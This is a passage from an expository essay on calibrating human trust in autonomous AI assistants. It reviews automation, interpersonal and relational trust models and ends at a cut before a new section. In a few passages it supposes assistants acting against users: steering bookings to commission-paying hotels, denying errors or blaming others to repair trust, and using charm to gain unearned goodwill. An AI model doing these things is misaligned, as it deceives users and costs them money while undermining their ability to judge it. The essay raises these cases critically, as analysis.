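# Trust calibration for autonomous AI assistants: human-automation, human-human and relational accounts

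## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to what the system can and will do. The idea comes from research on people who run aircraft, ships and factories alongside automatic controls, where too much trust and too little have both caused problems. In *Trust in automation*, a review that studies of AI assistants still start from, Lee and See (2004) give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The same problem now arises with AI assistants, which hold conversations with people and increasingly carry out tasks for them.

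Whether a user trusts an AI assistant depends on what she is trusting it to do. Suppose the assistant answers questions, books travel and spends her money. She may accept what it tells her about visa rules, since she can check a government page in a minute. If it books a flight, it has to get the dates, the airports and the spelling of her name right, and a mistake costs her a cancellation fee. Once it has her card details, she also has to wonder whether it picks a hotel because the hotel suits her or because the hotel pays the assistant's provider. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about colleagues and managers, but its advice to qualify every question about trust with "trust them to do what?" applies to assistants too.

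People do seem to trust agents more with some tasks than with others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an open-source agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. On a scale from 1 to 5, mean trust was 3.95 when the agent compared three internship offers and 3.10 when it wrote and sent an email to a professor. The sample is small, and the students also rated the email as the agent's least successful task (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the others), so weaker output may explain part of the difference in trust. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) found that 289 US adults with some experience of AI would hand over more of their travel and communication tasks than of their health or professional ones. Those respondents were rating written scenarios, though, which is quite different from letting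 a working agent act for them.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Their term "agent" covers both machines and people that act on the world on behalf of the person who trusts them. A user who already knows the answer, or has nothing to lose if the agent gets it wrong, doesn't need to trust the agent.

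Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the other party that make trust in it warranted. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, whatever one's attitude to the system. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. A traveller may rely on an assistant she distrusts because her train leaves in ten minutes, or ignore one she trusts because typing the request would take longer than doing the job herself.

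To distinguish such cases, Lee and See borrow a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For the booking assistant, the belief might be that its last four bookings were correct. The attitude is the user's sense that it will serve her well this time, the intention is her plan to let it book, and the behaviour is leaving the booking to it. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also influence these steps. A researcher who infers trust from behaviour alone will count the effects of these factors as trust, and would judge an overworked operator who leaves the autopilot on to be a trusting one.

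Mayer and colleagues define trust differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and her willingness doesn't depend on being able to monitor or control what they do. In Lee and See's sequence this is an intention, which is one step closer to action than an attitude. They object to the definition because factors other than trust can more easily affect an intention. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from behaviour. In their model a person compares her trust in the other party with the risk she perceives, and acts only if the trust is greater. Someone whose trust in an assistant stays the same could therefore let it buy a refundable train ticket but stop it from buying a non-refundable flight.

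The two definitions differ more fundamentally on what can be trusted. Mayer and colleagues limit trust to an identifiable party that the truster perceives as acting with a will of its own. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Applying their definition to an assistant means deciding whether it is more like a colleague or more like the weather, a question Lee and See's definition leaves open. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, observe that automation researchers widely accept the term "attitude", while those who study trust between people commonly write of "willingness". They suspect that the difference comes from theories of how people adopt technology.

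Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust when some outside control protects them. A user who approves every purchase before an AI assistant makes it risks little from the assistant's choices, so her continued use of it is weak evidence that she trusts it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See explain calibration with a graph that has the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal line, where the two are equal. Points above the line represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and points below it represent distrust, where trust falls short.

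A person's trust can match an assistant's reliability on average and still be wrong for each kind of task. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant gets 95 of 100 factual questions right, 80 of 100 simple bookings, and 50 of 100 trips with several connections. A user who gives it equal numbers of each and expects 75 successes in 100 from all three has the average exactly right. But she double-checks facts that seldom need it and leaves the difficult trips to a system that fails on half of them. Her trust lacks functional specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function rather than to the system as a whole.

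Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of system capability. Another user might rank the three jobs correctly but expect 78, 75 and 72 successes. Her trust then varies by only 6 points while the system's capability varies by 45, so she will treat the jobs much alike even though she has noticed that they differ.

Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Suppose an airline redesigns its website and the assistant starts entering dates in the wrong boxes. A user whose trust has high temporal specificity will trust the assistant less with that airline from then on, while a user whose trust has low temporal specificity will keep judging it by last month's performance. Lee and See add that trust should change when the situation does, even before any failure, which is hard for a user who cannot see inside the system.

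Lee and See label the horizontal axis of their graph "automation capability" and put "trustworthiness" in brackets beneath it, as if the two terms meant the same thing. They nearly do for an autopilot, but they need not for an assistant whose provider takes a commission on bookings, since it may be able to find the cheapest fare and still recommend another. Calibration is therefore better understood as the match between trust and actual trustworthiness, which includes capability.

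### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means relying on a system where it is wrong or unfit for the job. Under-reliance means refusing its help where it is right or fit. The older literature calls these misuse and disuse, after Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who reviewed how operators use automation. (Current writing on AI safety usually uses "misuse" to mean malicious use, which is not the sense here.) They trace failures of monitoring and biased decisions to misuse, and name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often forget how rare a fault is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. If a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and the alarm sounds wrongly in 1% of the remaining checks, operators hear about ten false alarms for every real one and may well start ignoring them all. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate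 a function without regard for its effect on the people who work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so poor reliance is not always the user's fault.

Overtrust and distrust are attitudes, while over-reliance and under-reliance are behaviors. Overtrust makes over-reliance more likely, but a hurried person can over-rely without overtrusting. Even a user whose trust is perfectly calibrated can over-rely if each case is counted separately. If she knows that her assistant answers 95 questions in 100 correctly and sensibly accepts every answer on minor matters, she will still act on about five wrong answers in every 100. Whether this is a failure depends on how much time and effort checking would have taken, and researchers who define over-reliance with a formula must decide whether to count such cases.

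### What trust rests on

Earlier writers had thought many traits made people trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduced these to ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See pair these three with the bases of trust in automation that Lee had set out earlier with Neville Moray: performance, process and purpose.

| Between people | In automation | An example of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill within some domain | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | A colleague with a record of sound analysis; an assistant with a record of correct bookings |
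| Integrity: keeping to principles the other person accepts | Process: how the system works, and whether that suits the task | A manager whose actions match her words; an assistant that compares fares by a method its user understands and accepts |
| Benevolence: wanting to do good to the other person, profit aside | Purpose: why the designers built the system, and whether the present use falls within their intent | A mentor who protects a junior colleague after a mistake; a booking assistant whose designers built it to serve travellers |

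The bases can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues imagine a highly skilled mentor, known to be honest, who has no particular attachment to a junior employee. The employee would be right to hesitate before telling him about her mistakes, since he might use the information to help the company at her expense. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works could also damage her career. According to Lee and See, trust that rests on several bases tends to be steadier than trust that rests on one.

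Ability matches performance closely, but benevolence differs from purpose. Benevolence, as Mayer and colleagues describe it, includes an attachment to a particular person, and it is hard to see what would count as such an attachment in a product with millions of users. Users can, however, ask about the company behind the product. Wheeler and colleagues had respondents rate how far an agent might be optimised for its provider's business goals rather than the respondents' own needs. Lee and See's description of purpose does not quite cover this worry, because an assistant that steers travellers towards partner hotels may be operating exactly as its designers intended.

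### What autonomy adds

An assistant's autonomy is the extent to which it chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step instruction or approval. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The EU's AI Act, quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. For example, a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple program that runs calculations unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy. They grade autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator at the lowest level through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer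 at the highest.

Autonomy adds to what a user has to judge. Besides asking whether an assistant's answers are right, she has to predict what it will do and decide whether it may do so without asking. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should check with their users, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, is a reasonable reading of the request. The user's words also fit deleting the image permanently, but that is harder to justify because it can't be undone.

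The students who worked with OpenClaw felt this difference. When Pochampally and colleagues asked how much they wanted the agent to seek approval before acting, the mean rating was 4.65 out of 5 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for everything else. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without a confirmation step. Yet the task was to draft and send an email, and one student who had told the agent to send it still thought it should have paused for a person to review the text. So the students did not treat the instruction as full authorisation. Pochampally and colleagues connect the quality of an agent's output with ability and its respect for the user's limits with integrity, so by their account an agent can do well on one and badly on the other in a single action. The study cannot separate three possible reasons why the email in particular provoked this reaction: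 it was irreversible, another person would see it, and it touched a social relationship.

The result is consistent with the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, in which communication was among the areas people were most willing to delegate. People can want an assistant to do nearly all the work on an email and still want to send it themselves.

Research on automation began with people supervising machines in well-defined tasks. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee (Jessica Lee, not the John Lee of the 2004 review) write that more capable and interactive systems have challenged this model. Researchers now work with three accounts of trust. The human-automation view treats trust as a user's learned estimate of how far she can rely on a machine. The human-human view applies models of trust between people to machines. The relational view studies the user and the system as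 a pair, and treats trusting as a continuing process between them that depends on how well the system responds as the situation and the user's goals change.

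## The human-automation view: learning how far a machine can be relied on

On the human-automation view, a supervisor's trust in a machine is her judgment of whether it will do a particular job, under present conditions, better than she would do it herself. She forms and updates this judgment mainly by watching the machine work. Unlike someone taking on a colleague, she doesn't need to know whether the machine likes her or keeps its promises.

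On this view, researchers can study trust by controlling how reliable a machine is. For example, they can make a pump deliver 10% more than each operator asks for, then record who keeps using the automatic control and whether doing so worsens their results. They can't set a colleague's loyalty to a known level. The view also doesn't assume that a machine has motives or cares what its user thinks of it, though that assumption is harder to avoid with assistants that talk than it was with pumps.

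### From supervision to a theory of trust

The view grew out of research on supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated system and intervenes when needed. Lee and See credit the engineer Thomas Sheridan with suggesting, as early as 1975, that trust might govern how people deal with automation as it governs how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir developed the suggestion into a theory in papers published in 1987 and 1994.

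Muir based her account of trust in machines on research about people, as Jieun Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. From the sociologist Bernard Barber, Muir took the idea that trust consists of expectations that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will be competent in their roles, and that they will honour duties to put someone else's interests first. From the psychologist John Rempel and his colleagues, who studied close relationships, she took the idea that trust develops in stages. People first find a partner's acts predictable, then come to see the partner as dependable, and finally have faith in how the partner will behave in situations that haven't arisen yet. Muir expected trust in a machine to grow in the same order. The human-automation view therefore began by applying a model of trust between people to machines.

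### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Neville Moray tested the theory with a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt the simulation for 12 male students in Japan, describes the operator's task. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk goes back to the vat, while hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much as possible without letting the vat run dry, which would shut the plant down. The operator sets the heating by hand, but can either type in a pump rate or switch the pump to automatic control.

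Following Muir and Moray, Lee put faults into both the pump and its display. The pump delivered exactly the rate requested, 10% more, or a rate that varied randomly around the request. The display showed the true rate, a rate 10% too high, or a randomly wrong one. Every operator ran the plant with all nine combinations of pump and display. After each run, they marked separate 100-millimetre lines to show how far they trusted the pump and how competent, predictable and dependable they found it.

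In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component. Operators used automation they trusted and switched to manual control when they distrusted it.

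The kind of fault mattered as well as its size. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. If a pump always runs 10% fast, an operator who wants a rate of 100 can set it to about 91, but she can't correct for an error that changes every time. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to influence users' trust, reports a similar result for an unmanned ground vehicle, which operators learned to trust despite its low competence as long as it behaved consistently. An AI assistant that answers a question correctly and then gets a slightly reworded version wrong has a fault more like the changing error, the kind that damages trust more.

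*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which John Lee and Moray gave operators more to decide. People ran a plant with two pumps and a heater, and could set each to manual or automatic. John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), contains four experiments on the plant and reports that transient and continuous faults both affected trust gradually, over several trials. After a transient fault, trust fell and then rose. With a continuous fault, it kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to accommodate it.

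Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation that predicts an operator's trust from her earlier trust, the plant's output and the occurrence of pump faults. In simplified form:

*trust now = a × trust after the last trial + b × output − c × fault*

Here *fault* is 1 if a pump has just failed and 0 if not, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the past carries over. Suppose, with invented figures, that *a* is 0.6 and one fault takes 20 points off an operator's trust. If everything then works normally, the fault still lowers her trust by 12 points after the next trial, about 7 after the second, and about 4 after the third. The higher *a* is, the longer she takes to forgive the fault and to notice that a good system has deteriorated.

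This simple equation implies that trust returns to its old level once the plant is working properly again, but the trust of Lee and Moray's operators did not fully recover. Lee and See suggest that this may be because people who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic controller was doing. Failures also seem to affect trust more than successes do, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* notes from several studies. An equation with fixed weights instead gives good and bad trials equal and opposite effects, unless it has a separate term for faults.

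### Trust compared with self-confidence

Operators decided whether to use the automatic controllers by weighing their trust in them against confidence in their own ability to run the plant manually. They preferred manual control when self-confidence was high and trust was low, and automatic control when the reverse was true.

A simple way to express this is to subtract a person's trust in herself from her trust in the machine. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of people matching photographs of faces with the help of an algorithm, does so with two questions derived from Lee and Moray, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. A person who gives the algorithm 7 and herself 9 has a relative trust of −2 and would be expected to rely on her own eyes. Someone who gives the algorithm 5 and herself 3 has a relative trust of +2 and is more likely to use the algorithm,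 even though she trusts it less than the first person does.

In John Lee's second experiment, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. These figures are high for a psychological model, but trust and self-confidence would explain less without the biases, which corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation. In a third experiment, the model also described what operators did under different fault conditions.

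Later results mostly fit the pattern. Lee and See cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of a real-world automation system, reviews the plant experiments and notes that operators turned to unreliable automation when faults made the plant too hard to manage by hand. A user may likewise rely on an unreliable AI assistant to translate a letter into a language she can't read.

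Self-confidence can be badly calibrated too. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation whose performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs. A user who overrates her own skill could therefore judge an assistant's reliability perfectly and still refuse help she ought to accept, and better information about the assistant would not correct that mistake.

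There is also evidence that trust can fail to follow reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, one group's automation became more reliable from block to block and another group's became less reliable. If trust is a learned estimate, it should have risen in the first group and fallen in the second. The study, which had about 80 participants, found no such divergence (p = .74), and trust did not change consistently over time in either direction. Jieun Lee likewise concluded from her experiments that failures, and the type of failure, may have relatively small effects on trust in process control tasks. These results suggest that seeing a machine perform well or badly isn't always enough to change how much people trust it, perhaps because they can't readily tell which outcomes the machine caused.

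### Lee and See's loop

Lee and See borrowed from social psychology a sequence that runs one way, from belief to behaviour. They made it a loop to explain why trust can stabilise in one person and fluctuate in another. What a person does with a system determines what she sees of it next, and what she sees changes her beliefs.

For a user deciding whether to let an assistant handle her train bookings, the loop begins with what she sees on the screen and what the provider and her friends tell her. Hearsay alone can have a large effect. Lee and See report that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but that a rumour understating the number of false alarms counteracted this effect. From such information, the user forms beliefs about what the assistant does, how it works and what it is for.

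Her beliefs then influence her trust, partly through calculation. Lee and See distinguish analytic judgement, in which she reasons from the evidence, from analogical judgement, in which she puts the assistant into a familiar category and trusts it as she would other members of that category. They consider feeling the most important influence. An unexpected mistake makes her uneasy, and her unease affects how she interprets whatever happens next.

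Trust, together with pressures such as workload and perceived risk, shapes whether she intends to rely on the assistant, and she does so if circumstances allow. Its performance then depends partly on things outside both of them, as an autopilot's depends on weather and maintenance. The result gives her new information, and the loop starts again.

Because each cycle affects the next, small differences in trust can grow. If two operators begin with nearly the same trust, but only one has enough to switch the automation on, that operator sees it work and trusts it more. The other operates by hand, gains no such experience, and may come to trust it even less. Lee and See use this to explain why people often end up with fully automatic or fully manual control, and why individuals differ so much. It also helps explain why first experiences have a lasting effect. People trust a system less if it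 starts out unreliable and improves than if it starts out reliable and declines. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) turned this part of the theory into a quantitative model, in which a preference for automatic or manual control evolves over a series of decisions.

### Two traps

The loop can leave people stuck with too little trust. Someone who distrusts a system doesn't use it, so she may never discover that it has improved. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators could switch a robot between fully autonomous and assisted navigation. The operators took longer to return to autonomy after its reliability improved than they had taken to abandon it.

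How easily a user can correct mistaken distrust depends on what the system does. Lee and See point out that a person can watch automation that gathers information even when she isn't relying on it. An operator can ignore a cue that marks a possible target, look for herself, and see whether the cue was right. But she can't watch an automatic pump controller work while she is controlling the pump herself. AI assistants do both kinds of job. A user who ignores an assistant's advice about restaurants can still find out whether the advice was good, but one who never lets it make a booking can't learn how well it does so unless it can show her what it would have done. Distrust is therefore likely to become harder to correct as assistants move from giving advice to taking action.

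The opposite problem is that people watch a trusted system less. Muir and Moray found that monitoring fell as trust rose, and in John Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored untrusted automation more often. Trust may then keep growing despite occasional faults, because nobody sees them. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who had several other tasks missed failures in a highly reliable system, whereas people who only had to monitor it caught nearly all of them. Experienced pilots did no better than novices, and making the faults rarer did not change the result. Giving the monitoring task back to people for 10 minutes made them considerably better at detecting failures afterwards.

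Monitoring less can be reasonable, however. Lee and See acknowledge Moray's argument that operators may be balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. Suppose the user can check a booking in one minute and reliably catch any error, and that she loses 30 minutes to each error she misses. Checking saves time overall only if more than one booking in 30 is wrong. If the assistant gets one in 100 wrong, she is right not to check. If an update then raises the rate to one in 10, checking would be worthwhile, but she has stopped checking, which is how she would have discovered the change. She will find out about some errors anyway, such as a ticket for the wrong day, but she may not notice an unnecessarily expensive fare.

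### How machines differ from people

Lee and See borrow heavily from research on people, but they warn against applying it too freely to automation, mainly because automation has no intentions. Trust between people draws on loyalty, benevolence and shared values, which all concern what the other person means to do. An autopilot doesn't mean to do anything, although it embodies its designers' intentions. Lee and See recognise that users might still attribute motives to a machine as it becomes more sophisticated, especially if it can speak.

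Assistants do speak, and the attribution seems to have measurable effects on trust. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* reports findings by Harrison McKnight and collaborators that the more human-like a technology is, the more people's reported trust in it resembles their trust in other people. These findings concern what users feel, though, and Lee and See's warning against taking a friendly manner as evidence of goodwill still holds.

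Their fallback of looking to the designers' intentions has become less useful. It worked well when a machine did a fixed job, but an assistant that chooses its own steps will meet situations its designers never considered. Whether or not such a system has intentions of its own, the user has to predict its choices, and knowing why the provider built it will only partly help her do that.

Another reason for caution is that trust in a machine may develop in a different order from trust in a person. Among Rempel's couples, trust began with observed behaviour and reached faith last. Among Muir and Moray's operators, faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, and only later predictability. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having a written description of the automation's purpose before they had much experience of its performance. They don't think this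 makes trust in machines fundamentally different from trust between people, since members of a temporary team also have to trust one another before anyone has a track record.

The reversed order has not held up well. Jieun Lee found that dependability, not faith, best predicted trust from the beginning and generally continued to do so. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, a journal article from the same group, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) describe their data as inconsistent with Muir and Moray's. The replication was small, and its participants used automatic control much more than the original operators had, so its results may reflect people who grew up with automation. Either way, Muir and Moray's sequence looks like a poor guide to how people today will come to trust an assistant.

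The more modest claim, that early trust can rest on stated purpose, applies naturally to assistants, because a new user has a product description and perhaps a friend's recommendation, but no record of performance. Yet a general assistant's purpose is to help with almost anything, so she learns very little from it about what the assistant is good at. Lee and See mention a study in which people thought a television set that showed only news offered better content than one that showed everything. Users can take a specialised machine's purpose as a hint about where to trust it, though the hint is sometimes misleading, but with a general assistant they have to find out task by task.

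People may also expect a machine, unlike a person, not to err. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) include this expectation in their comparison, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*. It can lead users to trust a machine too much before its first mistake and too little afterwards, when they may treat an ordinary error rate as proof that it is broken. Lee and See cite evidence that people who expect perfection can stop using automation once they find it imperfect. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because of this expectation.

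It is uncertain how far this applies to assistants. The research mostly concerns aids with one job and a clear right answer, and many people who use an assistant have already seen it make mistakes or read a warning that it will. My guess is that the expectation varies with the task, but these studies don't test that. A user might be shocked when an assistant gets a sum wrong but shrug off a bad restaurant recommendation, much as she would one from a friend.

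Lee and See's remaining reason is that trust between people is symmetrical, unlike trust in machines. Two colleagues each know that the other is forming an opinion of them, and either may behave well to be trusted. A pump controller is unaffected by its operator's opinion. Lee and See support the point with an experiment from *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), in which operators delegated somewhat differently to automation and to supposed human partners.

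Assistants have reduced this difference more than any other. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, proposed that automation could model how trustworthy its user is by estimating from past interactions what she is likely to do in given circumstances. It might then suggest an easier way of working, or disable an option that she tends to misuse. Sheridan offered this as a concept, without data, but assistants that remember a user's preferences and adjust their answers to her already do a simple version of it. However, an assistant still has nothing of its own to lose by taking a user's word for something, although its provider may, whereas a user who trusts an assistant with her card details can lose money.

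An assistant that adapts to its user also makes the human-automation view harder to apply. The faulty pump ran 10% fast whoever operated it, so researchers could compare an operator's trust with a fixed error. If an assistant gives fuller explanations to a sceptical user and shorter ones to a trusting user, its reliability for each user may depend partly on how that user treats it. Researchers can still measure how often it is wrong, but they may have to do so separately for each user, and again when that user's habits change.

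## The human-human view: trusting an assistant as one trusts a person

On the human-human view, a user judges an assistant much as she would judge a new colleague. She wants to know whether it does good work, and whether it will keep to what they agreed and look after her interests when she isn't watching. The view rests on two claims, that people respond to machines socially whether or not they mean to, and that some assistants now have enough discretion for questions about integrity and goodwill to matter. Either claim could be true without the other, so people might treat an assistant like a colleague and be wrong to do so.

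### People are polite to computers

If a teacher asks her students how the lesson went, they will probably answer more kindly than if somebody else asks. Reeves and Nass (1996) report in *The Media Equation* that people treat computers the same way. In one experiment, expert computer users took a lesson from a talking computer, sat a test, and then heard the computer assess their performance and praise its own. They then answered the same 21 questions, in the same order, about how well the computer had done. A third answered on that computer, a third on another computer across the room, and a third on paper. Those who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it significantly higher than the others did. A follow-up with a text-only computer produced the same pattern.

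The participants denied that they had been polite. Reeves and Nass think people rarely believe that computers have feelings. In their view, people respond socially to machines while knowing that it makes no sense, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. People can override the response, as frightened filmgoers do when they remind themselves that it's only a film, but this takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or busy.

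Researchers therefore can't learn about these responses just by asking people. An assistant that asks how it did after a booking will probably also get kinder ratings than a form from somebody else would.

Li and colleagues review related findings, including that people apply gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices and behave generously towards computers in economic games. Nass suspected that people would be more likely to respond in such ways if a computer used language, had a voice, interacted back and forth, behaved unpredictably or did a job that people usually do. Today's assistants have most of these features.

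Social responses to machines can still be weaker than responses to people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to please an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz also used an experiment on text conversations to challenge the idea that the two kinds of interaction are alike. Politeness is only modest evidence of trust, because people risk nothing by rating a computer tutor generously but might lose money by giving an assistant a credit card.

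### What a reliability figure leaves out

Suppose two assistants each book hotels without error 98 times in 100. The user always asks for somewhere central for under £150 a night, and several hotels usually qualify. One assistant picks the hotel that best fits what it knows about her, at £120. The other picks a similar one at £145 because that hotel pays the assistant's provider a commission. Both have followed her instructions and have the same measured reliability, but the second assistant costs her £25 more a night.

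A defender of the human-automation view could still treat this as a question of reliability by counting a booking as correct only when it was the best one for her, which would sharply lower the second assistant's score. That works when somebody can say which booking was best. But users give an assistant discretion largely because they don't want to work that out themselves, and an assistant that takes on varied jobs will meet some for which there are no earlier cases to count. With people, we usually handle this by learning what someone cares about. A user who knows that a colleague puts her interests first can roughly predict what he will do about a cancelled flight or a double-booked room, even if she has never seen him deal with either.

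Research has moved toward the human-human view. According to Li and colleagues, early models of trust in automation focused on performance, but as AI advanced, researchers began to consider the intentions people attribute to a system and the ethics of what it does.

In 2018 Ewart de Visser, Richard Pak and Tyler Shaw argued that people are moving from using computers as tools to having relationships with autonomous entities that act on their behalf. Designers should therefore treat the connection as more like one between two people than one between a person and her tools. Drawing on research on people at work, they argued that an autonomous system should be able to build trust and actively repair it. People expect a colleague who books the wrong flight, for example, to admit the mistake, explain it and put it right.

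This argument is partly a description of how relations with machines are changing and partly a recommendation to build machines that will change them further. An autonomous assistant can surprise its user in more ways, which is a good reason for it to explain its actions and correct its mistakes, but not a reason for it to do so as a person would. A record of what it did and a button that reverses it might help the user more than an apology.

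*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) uses the 2018 definition of trust repair as an act by which an autonomous system tries to restore a person's trust after doing something that lowered it. Experiments on apologies and other repairs have had inconsistent results. Another problem is that the definition applies whether or not the lost trust was deserved. If an assistant has shown that it can't handle connecting flights, the user's lower trust may be correct.

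### Trust as a running account

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) later deals with this problem by adding acts that lower trust. It distinguishes repair, for trust that has fallen too low, from dampening, for trust that has risen too high. A machine dampens trust when, for example, it asks for help or warns that it may do badly under present conditions. The theory is mainly about robots but also covers software agents.

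De Visser and colleagues take their definitions of trust and trustworthiness from Mayer and colleagues. Each partner in a team predicts how trustworthy the other is, decides how vulnerable to be to the other on the current task, and adjusts after seeing the result. This process, called passive calibration, closely resembles Lee and See's loop. In active calibration, which has no counterpart in that loop, the machine also estimates what the user thinks of it. If it judges that the user is mistaken about how well it performs, it acts to correct the mistake.

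Both processes affect what de Visser and colleagues call relationship equity, a store of goodwill that builds up or runs down over the partners' history. They took the idea from John Gottman's research on couples, which plotted positive expressions minus negative ones as a running total. Couples who kept a surplus of positive behaviour did better in the short and long term, and later studies found that the balance also predicted team performance. Partners with plenty of goodwill can absorb a failure, but even a small failure may upset them when goodwill is low.

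We can score a user's first six jobs with a new booking assistant, using invented points. The first two, a restaurant table and a direct train, go well and add a point each. On the third, the assistant books two flights without noticing that the second leaves from a different airport. De Visser and colleagues call this a miss, because the machine did not predict the loss of trust, and they think misses may be both the most frequent case and the one that most needs repair. The mistake subtracts three points. The assistant explains what it got wrong and rebooks, which restores one point and brings the running total to 0.

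On the fourth job, another trip with a connection, the assistant warns her in advance that it is poor at checking transfers between airports. It makes a mistake, which she catches because she is looking for one. The warning is a hit, and the credit for it cancels the penalty for the mistake. On the fifth job, the assistant gives the same warning and nothing goes wrong. It still earns a point for the booking despite the false alarm, though repeated needless warnings could make her trust it less than it deserves. On the sixth job, it happens to find a fare at half the usual price. De Visser and colleagues also count unusually good luck as a trust violation, since it can leave a user expecting too much. The assistant earns another point and lowers her expectations by telling her that the fare was a temporary offer. The total is now 2.

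De Visser and colleagues describe relationship equity in two ways that give different results here. One is the difference between accumulated benefits and costs, which is 2 after these six jobs whatever order they came in. The other is the area under the line that the running total traces. Adding up the totals after each job gives an approximation: 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6. If the airport mistake had come first, the totals would have been −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 0. In general, if the jobs earn *x₁*, *x₂* and so on up to *xₙ*, then:

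*equity = n × x₁ + (n − 1) × x₂ + … + 1 × xₙ*

The first of *n* jobs therefore counts *n* times as much as the latest. This fits Lee and See's point that first experiences have a lasting effect. But giving the latest evidence the least weight is dangerous if an update has just made the assistant worse.

According to the theory, partners with little goodwill make explicit agreements about who owes what to whom, and when. After the airport mistake, for example, the user might require the assistant to ask for approval before any booking over £200. The theory predicts that the two will need fewer such rules as goodwill recovers.

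This prediction may well be right about people, but it would be poor advice. De Visser and colleagues include jokes and small talk among the exchanges that build trust, so a charming assistant could gain goodwill without getting better at airports. That goodwill would then soften the user's reaction to its next mistake. Dampening is meant to prevent this, but an assistant can only warn about weaknesses it can detect in itself. The model also assumes that the partners are sincere and benevolent. Its repairs include blaming somebody else and denying that an error occurred, and either might restore a user's trust without giving her a reason for it.

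The theory consists largely of propositions for others to test, and it leaves open how to measure trust. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) restates the theory and describes two findings that suggest caution. In early work with unmanned vehicles, people's trust grew with experience even though the robot made many mistakes. In another study, people asked moral questions of an agent that used a GPT language model. They rated it as morally competent and highly trustworthy, but found it lacking because it couldn't justify its judgements, and they had little intention of relying on it. This combination of high ratings and reluctance to rely on the agent is hard to explain with a model that has a single store of goodwill.

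### The objection that people can only rely on machines

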